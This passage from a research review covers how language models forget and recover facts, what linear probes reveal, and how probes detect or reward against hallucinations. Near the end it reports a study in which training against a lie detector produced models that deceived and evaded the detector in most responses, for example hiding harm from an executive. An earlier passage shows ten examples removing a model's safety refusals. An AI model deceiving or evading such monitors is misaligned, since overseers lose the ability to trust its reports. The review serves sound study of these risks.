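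Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a given task. Freezing the model's lower layers during the new training was the best method that used no old data. It raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

They found a similar pattern in safety training. Ten examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a new, fully obedient identity cut its rate of safe responses from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies that the original learning survived, because ten examples could teach a model a general habit of refusing, but not thousands of unrelated birthdays.

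In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how facts can disappear and return without any retraining on old data. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as hometown, into two halves, then gave one group of invented people (A) answers from one half and another group (B) answers from the other. After a transformer learned both groups, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed before the model learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

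The explanation uses an associative memory like the one in Kaplan and colleagues' account of interference, except that all the keys share a component. The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about hometowns share a component because they have nearly the same wording. Early in fine-tuning, all the new examples push the model towards the same half of the answers. If $\bar{\delta}$ is the average of their error gradients, the internal state $h_a$ of an old fact changes at a rate of about

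$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all their states move in the same way. Suppose the model's scores for Mia Holdner's hometown are 6 for Boston, which is correct, 3 for Denver and 2 for Austin. Suppose also that only Austin belongs to the new people's half, and that the common shift adds 5 to every answer in that half. Austin then leads with 7, so the model answers incorrectly. But Boston is still 3 points ahead of Denver, and removing the shift makes Boston the top answer again.

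Training later removes much of the shift by itself. Transformers contain normalization layers that keep the size of the internal state fixed, so a large common shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps while the model's guesses about the new people are wrong, but once the model starts to learn them individually, the shift interferes with this and training reduces it. Smaller changes specific to each old fact continue to build up and cause the slow decline. Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change in the logits of A's facts, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

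They then tracked facts that OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained model, had recalled correctly before fine-tuning. Training on invented people produced the same collapse, partial recovery and decline, and a training set four times as large made the collapse deeper and longer. Training on real products whose manufacturers the model couldn't name also caused a loss, but recall of the old facts never recovered. The researchers suggest that training doesn't remove the common shift in this case because a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, which keeps the shift useful.

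The change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix can be split into separate directions. Removing only the largest direction from every matrix restored most of the old facts after both kinds of training, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model recall fewer new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on new ones. This is strong evidence that many of the missing facts were still in the weights, although it comes from one small model, and the two kinds of new facts differ in more than the clues they contain.

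Kaplan and colleagues' 15-point loss looks more like the slow decline than the collapse. It developed as the model learned the unknown facts, and the known facts in their training data should have kept a common shift small. They also found that the representations of held-out places did not all drift together, which fits the slow decline.

### What a linear probe can detect

Another way to look for surviving facts is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. If $h$ is the list of activations for a statement, the probe's estimate that the statement is true is

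$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using statements they have already labelled as true or false. The language model itself doesn't change.

A probe that works on new statements shows that the activations contain information related to truth, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. The information may also fall short of the fact itself. For instance, a probe might detect that a name is unfamiliar, which would help it spot false birthplaces even if the model had no record of the true ones. Such a signal is plausible, since Zucchet and colleagues' models were less confident about people who did not appear in their training data.

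In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by comparing different answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. If the probe ranks answers better than any output-based score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

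One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

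The researchers tested Gemma and two other models of similar size, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. On average, the probe's score was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output-based score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the sampled answers, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one.

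Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. For many questions, then, the probe would have selected the correct answer if the model had produced it.

The study tested all three models only after instruction tuning. It therefore shows a gap between what the models represent and what they output, but not whether fine-tuning created, widened or narrowed that gap.

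### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Missing knowledge may now explain fewer than half of the largest models' errors on well-documented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' responses. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without this text. Two of these reversed the fact, such as by asking which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played their first show.

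GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test. Without reasoning, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. But it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

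Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each test and answering each question would seem to store 99.8% of facts and know only 81%. The definitions can't easily explain the difference between rare and popular facts, though, or the results for reversed questions. Models recalled fewer answers to reversed questions, but they were no worse at picking these answers from a list.

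Reasoning before answering often lets models recall stored facts they otherwise couldn't. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40% to 65% of such facts in reasoning models, compared with at most 20% of facts that didn't seem to be stored.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts, using three models whose reasoning they could switch on or off. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, so the extra computation helps by itself. The content of the reasoning helped too. The model could not correctly name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but it could when the researchers gave it facts from its own reasoning,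 including a list of earlier kings, after removing any statement that gave away the answer.

Recalling false facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 32.2% were correct when at least one was false. Harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains much of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared responses to the same question.

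These studies compare ways of questioning finished models. They suggest that fine-tuning could hide facts without erasing them, as Calderon and colleagues mention, but they also suggest that better post-training could improve recall. A direct test would track how training changes recall when the model must answer immediately. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) sets up such a test for reinforcement learning.

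### Flagging false statements as a model writes them

A probe can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it detects. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations word by word. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled the training text. On long responses from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe scored a false item above a true one in 87% of random pairs (an AUC of 0.87). Semantic entropy, which samples several responses and measures how much their meanings differ, had an AUC of 0.71 and takes far more computation.

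The labels contain errors. When the researchers inserted known mistakes into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Probes trained on one model also detected false statements written by other models. This makes the probes easier to reuse, but it also suggests that they don't depend entirely on the knowledge stored in the model that wrote the statement, and may respond partly to features of the text.

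A linear probe only reads activations, so it doesn't affect a model's abilities. Small trainable additions to the model raised the AUC to 0.90 but also changed the model, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to limit the changes.

### Training a model on the probe's signal

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes slightly more complex than linear ones to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. One set of probes finds doubtful claims in text written by Gemma 3 12B, and the model then keeps, retracts or corrects each claim. Another set scores the retractions and corrections.

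The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text, which led the model to make fewer false claims in what it wrote next, and 13 came from resolving the flagged claims. Applying the same monitoring and corrections to the untrained model reduced false claims by roughly 31%, which suggests that much of the benefit depends on keeping the probes running after training.

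Training reduced general ability only slightly. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. The trained model made about as many claims per response as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply learned to say less. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades, so any consistent errors it made would affect both.

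The main objection to this kind of training is that a model can raise its reward by making false claims that the probe misses, rather than by making fewer false claims. The probe's scores would then improve even as it became less reliable at detecting false claims. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by altering the activations being scored. After training, the probes worked equally well for choosing good corrections with either model's activations. This is evidence that the signal survived, at least over 360 training steps.

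In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) show that the outcome can be much worse. They define a deceptive response as one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, an internal log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive response tells an executive that nothing unusual has happened. The model has the information in its prompt, so this is much closer to misreporting than forgetting a birthday is.

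The researchers gave 2 points for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector catches a share $t$ of all lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average of

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

On average, lying earns less than the 1 point for honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model that learns which lies the detector misses earns 2 points for each of them. GRPO, in which the model tries out its own responses, can discover such lies. In some runs it produced models that deceived in more than 85% of responses while evading the detector. When the detector was accurate enough, or the penalty for departing from the original model was strong enough, GRPO produced honest models. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

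This detector also read the original model's activations, so freezing the copy that a probe reads doesn't prevent evasion. The difference in results may come from the incentives. Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded undetected lies more than the truth, whereas Prasad and colleagues gave no bonus for false claims. Ordinary preference training could fall between the two, if people prefer a confident, detailed response and don't notice that part of it is false. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might still teach a model to evade their probes. Checking a sample of the model's claims against outside sources throughout training would reveal this, because the share of false claims would stop falling while the probe's scores kept improving.
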